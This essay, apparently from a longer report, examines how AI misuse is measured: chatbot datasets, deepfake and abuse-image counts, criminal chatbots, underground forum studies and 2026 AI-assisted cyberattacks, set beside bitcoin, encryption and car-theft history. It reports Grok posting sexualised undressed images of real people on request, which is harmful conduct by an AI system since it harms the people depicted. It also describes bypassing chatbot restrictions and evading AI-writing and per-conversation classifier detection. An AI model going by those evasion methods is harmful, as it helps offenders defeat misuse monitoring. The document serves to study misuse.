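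The Allen Institute for AI built another collection, WildChat, by giving people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to let it publish their conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls it arguably the best public collection but notes that heavy users dominate it. Fraudsters have good reason to avoid a chatbot that asks them twice for permission to publish what they type, but a free service that requires no account may attract people whom OpenAI has banned. Nobody knows which of these opposing biases is stronger.

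Some of WildChat's users may not be people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the collection, and its analysis stops before September 2024 to avoid most of them. It also drops 3,099 internet addresses that appeared to belong to shared networks, along with their 677,000 conversations, about 218 per address. Shared addresses and possible automated use make counting people from internet addresses at least as hard here as it was on Tor.

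*ShareChat* (2025) compares five chatbots, using conversations that people had shared through public links. It found toxic language in users' messages in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the program used to detect it. The choice of program can therefore raise the measured rate by more than 40% for the same conversations. The rate was about 3% to 4% on Perplexity, which people use mainly as a search engine, and 11% to 13% on Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

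These percentages don't measure illegal use. One of the programs looks for insults, threats, obscenity and similar language, so it would count a user who swears at Grok as toxic but miss a polite phishing email. People also choose which conversations to share, and few would share one that shows them committing a crime.

### Incidents in the news

Incident databases cover many companies because they rely on news reports. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Volunteers submit articles about harm involving AI, and editors group articles about the same event into one incident. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

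These incidents include accidents, such as self-driving car crashes, as well as misuse, such as fraud. Each counts once, however many people it harmed. The total also depends on how interested journalists are in AI. If they tire of reporting fake celebrity adverts, the number of recorded incidents may fall even as the adverts become more common.

In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) used news reports to study the misuse profile, sorting about 200 cases from January 2023 to March 2024 by what the offender did and why. The most common aim was to influence public opinion, at 27% of cases, while scams and fraud made up 18%. But a fake recording of a president gets wide news coverage, while one of someone's grandson asking for bail money may go unreported, so scams and fraud could easily be the more common of the two.

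### The 96% figure for deepfakes

A deepfake is a video, picture or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to do or say something they never did. In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) found that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. They worked for Deeptrace, a Dutch company that sold deepfake-detection software. Their 96% is the early AI figure that most resembles Rimm's 83.5%.

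The researchers found 14,678 deepfake videos, nearly twice as many as seven months earlier. Of these, 13,254 were on websites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 were on large general pornography sites. Together these 14,056 videos make up 96% of the total. The researchers also looked at YouTube channels devoted to deepfakes, but only about 620 of all the videos they found were not pornographic.

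The 96% is therefore a share of the videos that researchers could find in places known for deepfakes, much as Rimm's 83.5% was a share of posts in 32 newsgroups. The 96% figure leaves out clips that people made for fun and sent to their friends. In September 2019, one of the most popular apps in China was Zao, a face-swapping app that put its users into scenes from famous films. If the researchers had counted 10,000 such clips, the pornographic share would have fallen from 96% to 57%.

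The comparison with Rimm is unfair to Deeptrace in one respect. Most of the pornography Rimm counted was lawful and the people in it had presumably agreed to appear, whereas nearly all deepfake pornography shows someone who hasn't agreed. Ajder and colleagues found that every person in the pornographic videos they analysed was a woman. Few laws dealt specifically with deepfake pornography in 2019. Publishing it without the consent of the person shown became a federal crime in the United States only in May 2025, so some of what Deeptrace counted would be considered misuse now but wasn't then.

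Four years later, the pornographic share looked the same. Security Hero, a website that reviews identity-protection services, counted 95,820 deepfake videos for its *2023 State of Deepfakes* and classed 98% as pornographic. But it too searched websites and channels that specialise in deepfakes, where the share would probably stay high however many other people took up the technology. The same thing happened with abuse material on onion sites.

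Security Hero's total was also much too low. In *Deepfake Porn Is Out of Control* (2023), Wired reported a researcher's count of 244,625 videos uploaded to 35 websites that host deepfake pornography. People uploaded 113,000 of them in the first nine months of 2023, compared with 73,000 in all of 2022. Because this count covers only pornography, it can't show what share of deepfakes are pornographic, but it is better evidence that the amount of deepfake pornography was growing quickly.

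Many lawful users have since started making AI videos. Google said in July 2025 that people had made more than 40 million videos with its Veo 3 model in about seven weeks. If we add all 244,625 pornographic deepfakes to these 40 million videos, the pornographic share of the total is about 0.6%. But most of Veo's videos don't imitate a real person, so they aren't deepfakes in Deeptrace's sense. The pornographic share of AI video has surely fallen sharply, but nobody has measured whether the pornographic share of videos imitating real people has fallen too.

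The number of sexual images can also rise suddenly when a company changes its product. Around the new year of 2026, many users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million, or 65%, were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of the sexualised images appeared to show children.

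This design is much better than Deeptrace's because the researchers sampled from everything Grok had posted, which gave them a proper denominator. Chance alone could move the 65% by less than one percentage point. The figure for children rests on about 100 images, so chance could move it by about a fifth either way. But the group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it couldn't tell who had consented, so the 65% isn't an upper limit on either crime or harm. It also covers only 11 days of a craze on one website, so it would be a poor forecast of how people will use image generators next year.

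Fraud hardly appears in any of these counts, because criminals don't upload their fraudulent calls to websites. In 2019 criminals imitated a German chief executive's voice to take about €220,000 from a British energy company. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake. Even a complete count of deepfake videos on public websites would have included neither case. Participants in the 1995 debate about pornography overlooked fraud in the same way.

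### Counting AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them taken down, has human analysts look at each image. For *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), they examined a dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. They selected the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 of these broke British law.

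The count of 2,978 images established that people were already making such images in large numbers. Those images were 27% of the ones the analysts assessed and 15% of all those on the forum. Neither figure is the share of AI images in general that show abuse, because the analysts chose a forum for abusers.

The charity's later figures are for realistic AI-made videos of child abuse, of which it found 13 in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Better searching can't plausibly explain a 260-fold rise, particularly as video generators improved so much in those years. Still, both numbers are lower bounds, and analysts count a video only if they recognise it as artificial. Once AI videos can pass as real, analysts may file some of them as recordings of actual abuse, and the count could fall because the technology has improved.

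A rise in reports connected with generative AI doesn't necessarily mean that offenders are making more abuse images with it. In the United States, NCMEC received about 67,000 such reports in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the great majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it had gathered to train its AI models.

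Anthropic's child-safety figures are also easy to misread. In the first half of 2026, the company sent NCMEC 15,079 reports. Of these, 12,614 were hash matches, meaning that an uploaded file had the same digital fingerprint as a known abuse image. These matches reflect people uploading existing images to Claude rather than using it to make new ones. We also can't compare the total directly with the 5,005 for the previous half-year, because Anthropic then counted pieces of content instead of reports.

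### Misuse that leaves no record

All the company figures leave out people who run open models on their own computers, where no developer can monitor them. The Chinese campaign that OpenAI uncovered through one account also used models installed on its own machines. OpenAI learned about those models only because the account's owner wrote about them in ChatGPT.

This makes displacement particularly hard to notice. ChatGPT had refused to help the same user plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, but his later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without that help. In OpenAI's records this is a success, because the model refused and the company closed the account. A company with strict rules can therefore report falling misuse while its former users continue the misuse elsewhere.

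Much misuse also looks innocent when each request is read alone. Tamkin and colleagues found many accounts asking Claude for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and only the pattern across accounts showed that someone was using automated accounts to produce spam. The malware developers OpenAI banned in 2025 asked for pieces of code that are harmless on their own, and probably assembled them elsewhere. Google Threat Intelligence Group finds that offenders mostly use AI as everyone else does, to look things up and fix problems. A classifier applied to one conversation at a time will count most of this as lawful use.

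Investigators can sometimes tell afterwards that criminals used AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group believes that criminals used an AI model to find a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool and write code to exploit it. Google doesn't think they used its own model, Gemini. It inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook formatting, far too many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Offenders can learn to remove such signs. One scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many people regard as a sign of AI writing.

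Counting refused requests can cause the opposite problem by making a safe model look dangerous. If 100 people ask a strict model for a phishing email, and each tries ten wordings before giving up, its records will contain 1,000 malicious requests and no phishing emails. A lax model would give them 100 emails in 100 requests. The strict model therefore has ten times as much misuse if we count malicious requests, but none if we count only completed ones.

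## Whether criminals' use of AI has followed the earlier pattern

Most of the evidence suggests that criminals did not take up AI chatbots before the public, which counts against the idea that criminals usually adopt a technology first. Illegal use of bitcoin, by contrast, began to grow strongly three or four years before lawful use did.

The public adopted chatbots quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said a year later that 100 million people were using it every week.

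For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums. They found 97,895 discussions, started between November 2022 and December 2025, that contained a word such as "GPT", "prompt" or "model". A single matching word was enough, so the total doesn't measure criminal use of AI. They used a language model to sort the discussions, and it classified only 2.7% as being about using AI to write software or to hack. Roughly a fifth of those turned out to be irrelevant. The researchers therefore relied mainly on reading the posts, where they found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption to how cybercriminals work.

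### Criminal chatbots

In 2023, sellers began advertising chatbots such as WormGPT, which they presented as ChatGPT without the restrictions. Newspapers and security companies gave these products a lot of attention, but fewer than 25 discussions on the forums mentioned WormGPT at any one time. Forum users mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack from these chatbots or built working tools with them.

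People who said they had developed one much-publicised criminal chatbot admitted that anyone could get the same results by bypassing ChatGPT's restrictions. Hughes and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of 212 illicit AI services, which ran on only eight underlying services. Criminal chatbots were therefore largely hype, which helped their sellers find customers and gave security companies a threat to sell protection against.

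Offenders got more out of mainstream products. They used chatbots to mass-produce blog posts for advertising income, and text and image generators for romance scams. Beginners got little help with hacking because they could already copy ready-made programs from the same forums. From late 2024, people complained that tricks for getting round the chatbots' restrictions stopped working within days. Some switched to downloadable models, which were slower and less capable.

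Forums are a better guide to beginners and small traders than to organised gangs or government hackers. Someone who has found a profitable use for AI also has reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues accept this but argue that if AI had been making people much better at hacking, other members would have started selling guides and services, as they had with earlier methods. Their scepticism isn't fully independent of the earlier research on unskilled offenders, since Collier worked on both.

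A second archive shows a similar pattern for fraud. For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected about 373,000 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, a forum reachable through Tor. They sorted the communities by the stage of fraud each one covers, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the money. Talk of generative AI spread through the communities where people exchange knowledge but hardly reached those about carrying out fraud. It took 18 months after ChatGPT's release to appear in the community about attacking banks, and 27 months to appear in the one about laundering.

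Those delays probably exaggerate the difference. The main fraud community had about 26 times as many posts and comments as the one about banks. Even if members of both mentioned AI equally often per post, the first mention would tend to come much later in the smaller community.

Some criminals were certainly using AI by then. Sundriyal and colleagues cite more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud to the FBI in 2025, with losses of over $893 million. That equals about a twentieth of all losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024. The loss figure is a lower bound, because many victims can't tell whether the person who deceived them used AI.

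| | Ordinary use | Criminal use |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million people use ChatGPT weekly by November | Sellers advertise criminal chatbots and fake nude pictures |
| 2024 | 451 million consumer messages a day to ChatGPT in June | Interest in criminal chatbots fades; spammers and fraudsters use ordinary ones |
| 2025 | 2.6 billion messages a day in June | The FBI receives over 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud |
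| Early 2026 | Software companies widely adopt Claude to write code | Forum members do the same |
| Autumn 2026 | | Officials report a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks |

The entries for early 2026 come from an update to the Cambridge study that extended the data to 10 July 2026. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members started using Claude at about the same time as lawful programmers, and mostly for the same routine coding. Discussions that matched the search words also became about four times as frequent, although changes in which forums the archive covers could explain part of the increase.

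Fake sexual images are the main exception to this order, because offenders were among the first users of the technology. Deepfake pornography was already spreading in 2019, before most people had used an image generator. By the spring of 2023, a forum member was offering to make any woman in a photograph appear nude for $1 a picture.

### The autumn of 2026

On 24 November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). They attributed the rise to attackers combining automated security-testing tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The word "marked" doesn't show how large the rise was.

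The NCSC apparently noticed the rise in attacks using AI some time after it began. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as of 22 September, nobody had yet observed an increase in attacks to match the record number of software flaws that companies were fixing. Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that this was still true on 3 November. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise had begun in September. The earlier statements were about attacks in general and the later one was about attacks using AI, so they don't strictly conflict, but someone who relied on the earlier ones would have thought that nothing had changed.

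Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) lists 830 data breaches that companies reported to Japan's privacy regulator in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 303 for September. Reported breaches therefore rose from about 10 a day in September to about 52 a day in early October.

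Some of that increase may come from single attacks that produced many reports. A company has to report a breach even if the attackers broke into its supplier. On 13 November attackers breached Plaid, which handles customer data for other businesses, and about 2,200 of those businesses lost data, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of them filed a report, that one attack would add more to the regulator's count than all the breaches from April to mid-October.

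Later figures come from a private firm, MM Research Institute, which counts differently. It found 237 breaches in November. According to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches after Cyberattacks on Companies Soar in Japan* (2026), it also found that attackers had exposed 666 million records in the first 11 months of 2026, more than 13 times the total for all of 2025. About two thirds of those records leaked in October and November, and an eighth came from one email delivery company, so the total depends heavily on a few very large thefts.

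Nippon.com reports that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but none of these Japanese figures is a count of AI misuse. A company that has lost its customers' data may prefer to blame AI, just as TalkTalk blamed very smart criminals. Still, the timing fits reports from several other countries, and it is hard to think of another change in October that would raise breaches fivefold.

The FBI warned on 5 December that hackers, whom it didn't identify, had been using AI against organisations worldwide since at least October (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). An earlier FBI notice, reprinted as Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), concerned Artex, a free program that uses AI to test a network's defences automatically. Offenders, some with little technical skill, had been misusing it since at least August. Its developer withdrew it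 in October, but copies still circulate. Researchers found more than 1,600 installations visible on the internet in early November, any of which could belong to a lawful security tester rather than an offender.

Criminals have not yet mastered these tools. A security analyst quoted in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) says people on Russian-language forums are asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn. He is watching for someone to sell the attacks as a ready-made service, as happened with ransomware.

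### Which technology came first?

Heavy criminal use of AI for hacking began nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, when hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots. With bitcoin, heavy criminal use came before wide public use. Selection by need helps explain the difference. Bitcoin let drug buyers make payments that banks refused to handle. A chatbot helps a fraudster write an email much as it helps an estate agent, and neither needs unusual patience to use it.

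However, whether criminals came first can depend on how broadly we define the technology. Online payment as a whole was overwhelmingly lawful in 2011, when bitcoin was a small part of it with heavy criminal use. If we compare bitcoin with automated hacking tools instead of with all AI, the order of criminal and lawful adoption may not be reversed. Those tools began as products for security testers, but nobody has measured whether testers or offenders now make up most of their users.

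### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

The biggest difference is that AI's abilities keep changing. A bitcoin payment in 2017 did roughly what it had done in 2011, so early and later buyers misused much the same thing. AI models improve from month to month, so an early figure shows what offenders did with weaker models. Hughes and colleagues found no credible accounts in their forum data of anyone using AI to find new software flaws. That was good evidence about the period it covered, but their update ended in July 2026, and the FBI says the misuse of Artex began in August.

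AI models' hacking abilities are still rising. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC described a further "significant step up" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

This also gives forecasters of AI misuse an early signal that bitcoin's forecasters lacked. If open models stay about half a year behind closed ones on hacking tasks, people with downloaded models may be able to do by the summer of 2027 what the best closed models can do now. But they may not use that ability. Hughes and colleagues warn that laboratory demonstrations are a poor guide to what criminals do, because older, simpler methods may pay just as well. In the autumn attacks, many offenders managed with old open models, so better tools for directing a model may have mattered as much as better models.

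A company that runs its own AI model can also monitor for misuse and refuse requests, which nobody could do for bitcoin as a whole. The complaints on criminal forums suggest that refusals hinder offenders. Hughes and colleagues propose using the prices of illicit AI services to measure how well safeguards work, since a service that bypasses safeguards should cost more when those safeguards are effective. But no company monitors how people use downloaded models.

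A third difference is how much one offender can do. A drug buyer with bitcoin still buys drugs for one person, whereas a hacker with automated tools can attack many organisations at once. Suppose 1,000 hackers each attack 10 organisations a month, making 10,000 attacks. If 50 of them get software that lets each attack 1,000 organisations, the total rises to 59,500. The volume of misuse is then nearly six times as high, even though the number of offenders and their share of AI users haven't changed.

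Defenders can use the same models. Software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the maintainers of the Linux operating system fixed more than 1,000 in one month. But David Chismon, an NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because organisations can't yet trust automated defences to act on their own. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC nevertheless says ordinary good practice would stop nearly all the attacks it has seen, and that the tools are easy to detect.

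### What four remembered cases can support

People remember Bitcoin, the web, anonymity networks and encrypted messaging in this debate because someone noticed crime or pornography on them early and because they later became important. Both reasons make them a biased sample for judging whether early criminal use predicts later misuse.

Suppose 100 new technologies start out with mostly criminal users. The public takes up 20 of them, so the criminal share of their users falls. Another 30 stay small and criminal, and 50 disappear. A historian who studies only the 20 that became popular will find that the criminal share fell in every case, but someone who had predicted a fall for all 100 at the start would have been right only 20 times. The public never took up EncroChat, Sky ECC or Liberty Reserve, a digital currency business that the American authorities closed in 2013 and accused of laundering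 more than $6 billion.

Technologies that criminals ignored, such as e-readers, are missing too. Hughes and colleagues say many criminal experiments with technology fail before they reach any scale. Those failures leave few court cases for historians to find. Without technologies that had little early crime for comparison, we can't tell whether an early criminal reputation predicts later misuse. If misuse later became common in half of the technologies with that reputation and half of those without it, the reputation would be useless for forecasting.

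Choosing cases by their alarming early figures can also make misuse appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose misuse is always 10% of every technology's use, but early estimates range from 3% to 40% because the methods are poor. If newspapers report the 40% and better research later finds 10%, misuse will seem to have fallen by three quarters. Rimm's 83.5% is an extreme example, since much of the apparent fall from it came from a change in what was measured.

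Even a fair sample of four technologies would be too small. If the misuse share had fallen in all four, we could be 95% confident only that it falls in more than about 47% of similar technologies, because at a rate of 47% the chance of four falls out of four would be 0.47⁴, or about 5%. Only bitcoin and the web provide reasonable evidence of a fall, because nobody has measured the criminal share of encrypted messages and the surveys of onion services show no clear trend. With two cases, we could be 95% confident only that the share falls in more than about 22% of similar technologies.

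A fair study would start from a list made without knowing what happened next, such as every communication and payment product that trade magazines announced between 1980 and 2010. The researchers would pick products at random, keep those that failed, and search court records and newspapers equally hard for each one. They would define misuse in advance and estimate its share of each product's use at set times, perhaps two and ten years after launch. If misuse stayed common in 80% of the products that began with a lot of it and became common in 50% of the others, they would need about 40 products of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Data wouldn't exist for many products, and the researchers would have to report how many they dropped, since those products may differ from the rest.

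### What each view predicts for AI

If early criminal use shows what a technology is good for, the first kinds of AI misuse should last, and misuse should remain a large share of use. The first prediction has mostly held so far. Offenders were making spam, scam messages and fake sexual images in 2023, and they still are. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. But automated hacking hardly featured in the forum discussions of 2023, so the early kinds of misuse were an incomplete guide. The second prediction looks implausible for AI as a whole, because ordinary people send billions of messages a day, but it could still be right about products made for offenders.

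The second view, that ordinary users will dilute misuse, is harder to apply. Bitcoin's misuse share fell because lawful users arrived after the criminals, but a great many lawful users took up chatbots before criminals did, so much of the dilution may already have happened. If misuse now doubles every year while lawful use grows by 20% a year, a misuse share of 0.1% will rise to about 1.3% in five years. But lawful businesses are also adopting AI agents, each of which can carry out thousands of tasks. If they adopt agents faster than offenders do, the share of tasks that are misuse will fall. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether the misuse share will rise or fall.

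Those who would rather forecast the amount and kind of harm should expect both to get worse, because attackers can do more at lower cost. The events of autumn 2026 are the best evidence for this view so far. The NCSC goes further in *Cyber chief* (2026) and predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. If that happens, attacks could become more damaging on average as well as more frequent.

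The autumn's trend may not continue indefinitely. The attackers have been exploiting old weaknesses that organisations should have fixed years ago. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at America's National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does great damage but also clears the undergrowth that fed it. Criminals can also exhaust a market. Forum members complain that automated romance scams have made potential victims more suspicious, and that AI-written websites earn less as more people make them. So misuse could rise steeply for a year or two and then fall back, even if AI keeps improving.

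## Whether law pushed misuse down, and what policy can rest on an early figure

A technology's misuse share can fall because lawful use grows or because rules and police limit misuse. A government that does nothing can expect the next technology's share to fall only if growth in lawful use caused the earlier fall.

By TRM's figures, the illegal share of cryptocurrency volume fell from 2.4% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2024. Illegal volume fell from $73.3 billion to $64.5 billion, while total volume grew from about $3 trillion to about $5 trillion. If illegal volume hadn't fallen at all, the share would still have dropped to about 1.5%, so growth in total volume accounts for roughly five sixths of the fall.

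But this calculation leaves out the crimes that enforcement prevented. If illegal receipts would have doubled without identity checks, seizures and sanctions, enforcement had a large effect in 2024, even though the total fell by only an eighth. To measure enforcement's effect, researchers need a comparison group that the rules didn't reach. Such a group is rarely available for cryptocurrency, but there is one for car theft.

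### The crime harvest

In *Future Imperfect*, Ekblom describes a pattern that his fellow criminologist Ken Pease named the "crime harvest". A company designs a product without thinking about crime, and offenders discover how to exploit it. The company then adds security to a design that wasn't made for it, or makes customers follow inconvenient procedures. Ekblom's main example is the mobile phone, but he also describes a borough that introduced wheelie bins. Within weeks, burglars were climbing on them to get over garden walls and hiding stolen goods in them.

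Pease (2002), in *Cracking crime through design*, proposes reducing crime by changing the things people buy and use, rather than the people. On this account, misuse falls when someone makes it harder, however many lawful users there are. The fall may not last. Ekblom and Pease (2014), in *Innovation and Crime Prevention*, interpret the 1990s drop in crime across the West as a temporary advantage for those preventing it, gained largely through better car security.

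### What immobilisers did to car theft

An electronic immobiliser keeps a car's engine from starting unless a chip in the key transmits the right code. Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, traces its spread in the United States to a 1984 law. Congress required manufacturers to put identifying numbers on 14 parts of the most often stolen models, unless they fitted a device that was likely to work as well. General Motors, which made eight of the ten models with the highest theft rates, began fitting immobilisers in 1986.

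Farrell compared General Motors models that received immobilisers with similar American models that did not. The table gives thefts of new cars per 1,000 produced.

| | 1983–88 | 1992–95 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that received immobilisers | 9.5 | 2.1 | −78% |
| Similar models without them | 4.5 | 4.3 | −4% |

A general fall in crime would have reduced both rates, so the device very probably caused most of the difference. Numbering parts, which Congress had required, did little, apparently because professional thieves learned to remove the numbers. The law succeeded mainly through its exemption, which let manufacturers use a better method.

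Some thieves switched to other cars. Thefts of Chryslers and Hondas rose as General Motors and Ford protected their most stolen models, so Farrell's comparison may overstate how much theft fell overall. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, tried to measure this displacement in the Netherlands. The European Union required immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998, and the share of new Dutch cars with one rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. The device reduced a car's risk of theft by 72%, while the risk for older cars without it rose by 26%.

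Van Ours and Vollaard subtracted one percentage from the other to get a net reduction of 46%. This is rough because the two percentages apply to different groups of cars. If half of all cars had the device and all had started with the same risk, total thefts would have fallen by only 23%. Once every car has the device, thieves have no unprotected cars to switch to, and the reduction approaches 72%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net reduction at 40%. It calculates that preventing one theft takes 34 devices at €50 each, or €1,700.

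Farrell thinks the Dutch study underestimates the effect of immobilisers, partly because it left out sports and luxury cars. He credits immobilisers with the whole 80% fall in American car theft between 1990 and 2020. They clearly reduced theft, but the evidence that they caused the whole fall is much weaker. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that only about a third of American cars had an immobiliser twenty years after the device was introduced. Even if those cars had once accounted for two thirds of thefts, an 80% reduction in their risk would have cut total theft by only about 53%.

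Thieves also adapted, and after about ten years some had learned to reprogram a car's electronics. In the 2020s a security flaw in Hyundai and Kia cars led to a surge in thefts. In Britain joyriding nearly disappeared, but theft for resale continued.

The crime harvest fits technologies whose users are the victims better than technologies whose users are the offenders. Manufacturers can sell car owners protection from thieves because the owners want it, but a drug buyer doesn't want anyone to stop him from spending his bitcoin. When a technology's users are the offenders, governments have usually tried to restrict the tool or identify its users.

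### Encryption in the 1990s

In the 1990s the US government restricted encryption because it feared what spies, terrorists and criminals would do with it. Nobody had measured what share of users these groups made up. In 1997 Dorothy Denning and William Baugh, who took the police's worries seriously, estimated that encryption had come up in at least 500 criminal cases worldwide, but that figure doesn't show what share of use was criminal.

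American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. They could usually export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, so Netscape gave foreign customers a browser with much weaker protection than the one it sold to Americans. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one such key in eight days by trying values on spare computers. Offenders could easily get around the export rule by using PGP, a free program for encrypting email that had been circulating abroad since 1991.

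In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip for telephones. The chip would encrypt calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of its key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. Nobody had to buy one, so criminals could choose another phone. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that people could also use the chip's encryption without the police being able to listen. Each call carried data that let the police identify the right key, protected by a check only 16 bits long. A caller could try about 65,000 values until the other phone accepted false data.

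Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export strong encryption to most customers. But in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys that the old rules had required for exports, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

American courts counted only 22 wiretaps that encountered encryption in 2000, and the encryption stopped the police in none of them. By 2019, encryption was blocking state investigators in hundreds of wiretaps a year. The officials who promoted the Clipper chip were wrong about the next few years but largely right about the next quarter century. By 2019, though, millions of law-abiding people depended on encryption to shop and bank online.

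### Identity checks at exchanges

Cryptocurrency exchanges are easier to regulate than encryption software because they are companies with customers. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, applied those standards to exchanges (FATF, 2025). Exchanges must check who their customers are. Under the "travel rule", they must also include the names of the payer and the recipient when they send a customer's money to another exchange.

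Governments had no agreed figure for how much bitcoin activity was illegal when they adopted this standard. Chainalysis had put the share below 1% for 2018, while a paper by Foley and colleagues, published in 2019, estimated that 46% of transactions were illegal. The policy could be reasonable at either figure, because it requires checks on users instead of banning them.

The travel rule can't be why offenders' share of bitcoin users roughly halved, because that had happened by April 2017. Some countries already required exchanges to check identities, which may have lowered the share by making exchanges seem safe to ordinary investors, but illegal activity was still close to its peak.

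Countries have also been slow to apply the travel rule. FATF (2026) reports that 83% of surveyed jurisdictions had passed laws to implement the rule, up from 73% a year earlier, but that many do not yet supervise or enforce them effectively. FATF (2026) also finds that countries often assess the risks of cryptocurrency without taking effective measures against them. Even countries that ban cryptocurrency businesses have trouble finding the ones that operate anyway.

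Offenders have responded by using offshore exchanges and their own infrastructure. FATF describes a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025, and warns that a group with criminal links is developing a stablecoin designed to resist freezing. This displacement makes the rule's effect hard to measure. If crime moves from exchanges in a strict country to those in a lax one, comparing the two countries will overstate the rule's benefit.

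Identity checks also make it easier to link crimes to people, because police who trace stolen money to an exchange can ask for the account holder's name. A successful rule may therefore raise recorded misuse while actual misuse falls.

Identity checks take lawful customers a few minutes, and they also put those customers' personal data at risk. In May 2025 the exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff to hand over customers' details, including images of identity documents. The criminals wanted to impersonate Coinbase and defraud its customers.

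### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that makes cryptocurrency harder to trace by pooling many people's money. If 100 people each deposit one ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, each receives a secret code that lets them withdraw one ether to a new address. Someone watching a withdrawal has a 1% chance of guessing which depositor made it. Each new depositor improves privacy for all the others, so lawful users make a mixer more useful to offenders even as they lower the share of its use that is criminal.

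In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from using it. The Treasury said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen (WorldECR, 2025). But $7 billion was roughly all the money that had ever passed through it. Elliptic, a tracing company, had identified about $1.5 billion, or about a fifth, as the proceeds of crime. The judge in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* gave a similar share for mixers in general, writing that nearly a quarter of the money sent to them in 2022 was tied to laundering (Willett, 2024). Both shares are lower-bound estimates.

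The Treasury could not shut down the mixer, which ran as programs on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2020, the mixer's developers had permanently given up their power to change or remove the programs that held the money.

The sanctions still greatly reduced the use of Tornado Cash. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues found in *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024) that average weekly transactions fell by 72% and deposits fell from 1,184 to 307. Its main websites went offline, and some exchanges blocked money connected with it. But by the end of 2023 most of its pools held more than before the sanctions, because the remaining users deposited more than they withdrew. Two years after the sanctions, Axios called the results mixed in *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024).

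Brownworth and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the people who left Tornado Cash were offenders. Some offenders certainly stayed or came back. United Nations monitors reported that North Korea had laundered $147.5 million through it in March 2024, while the sanctions were in force. Lawful users had more reason than offenders to obey the sanctions. Six lawful users sued over them, including Tyler Almeida, who had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him.

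The users won their appeal in November 2024. Levin, McDonald and colleagues, in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*, explain that the case depended on the meaning of "property". The Treasury may block foreigners' property, but the judges held that software nobody can own or control is not property. Judge Willett called the worries about laundering "undeniably legitimate" and suggested that Congress might update the law. He didn't have to decide what share of the mixer's use was criminal.

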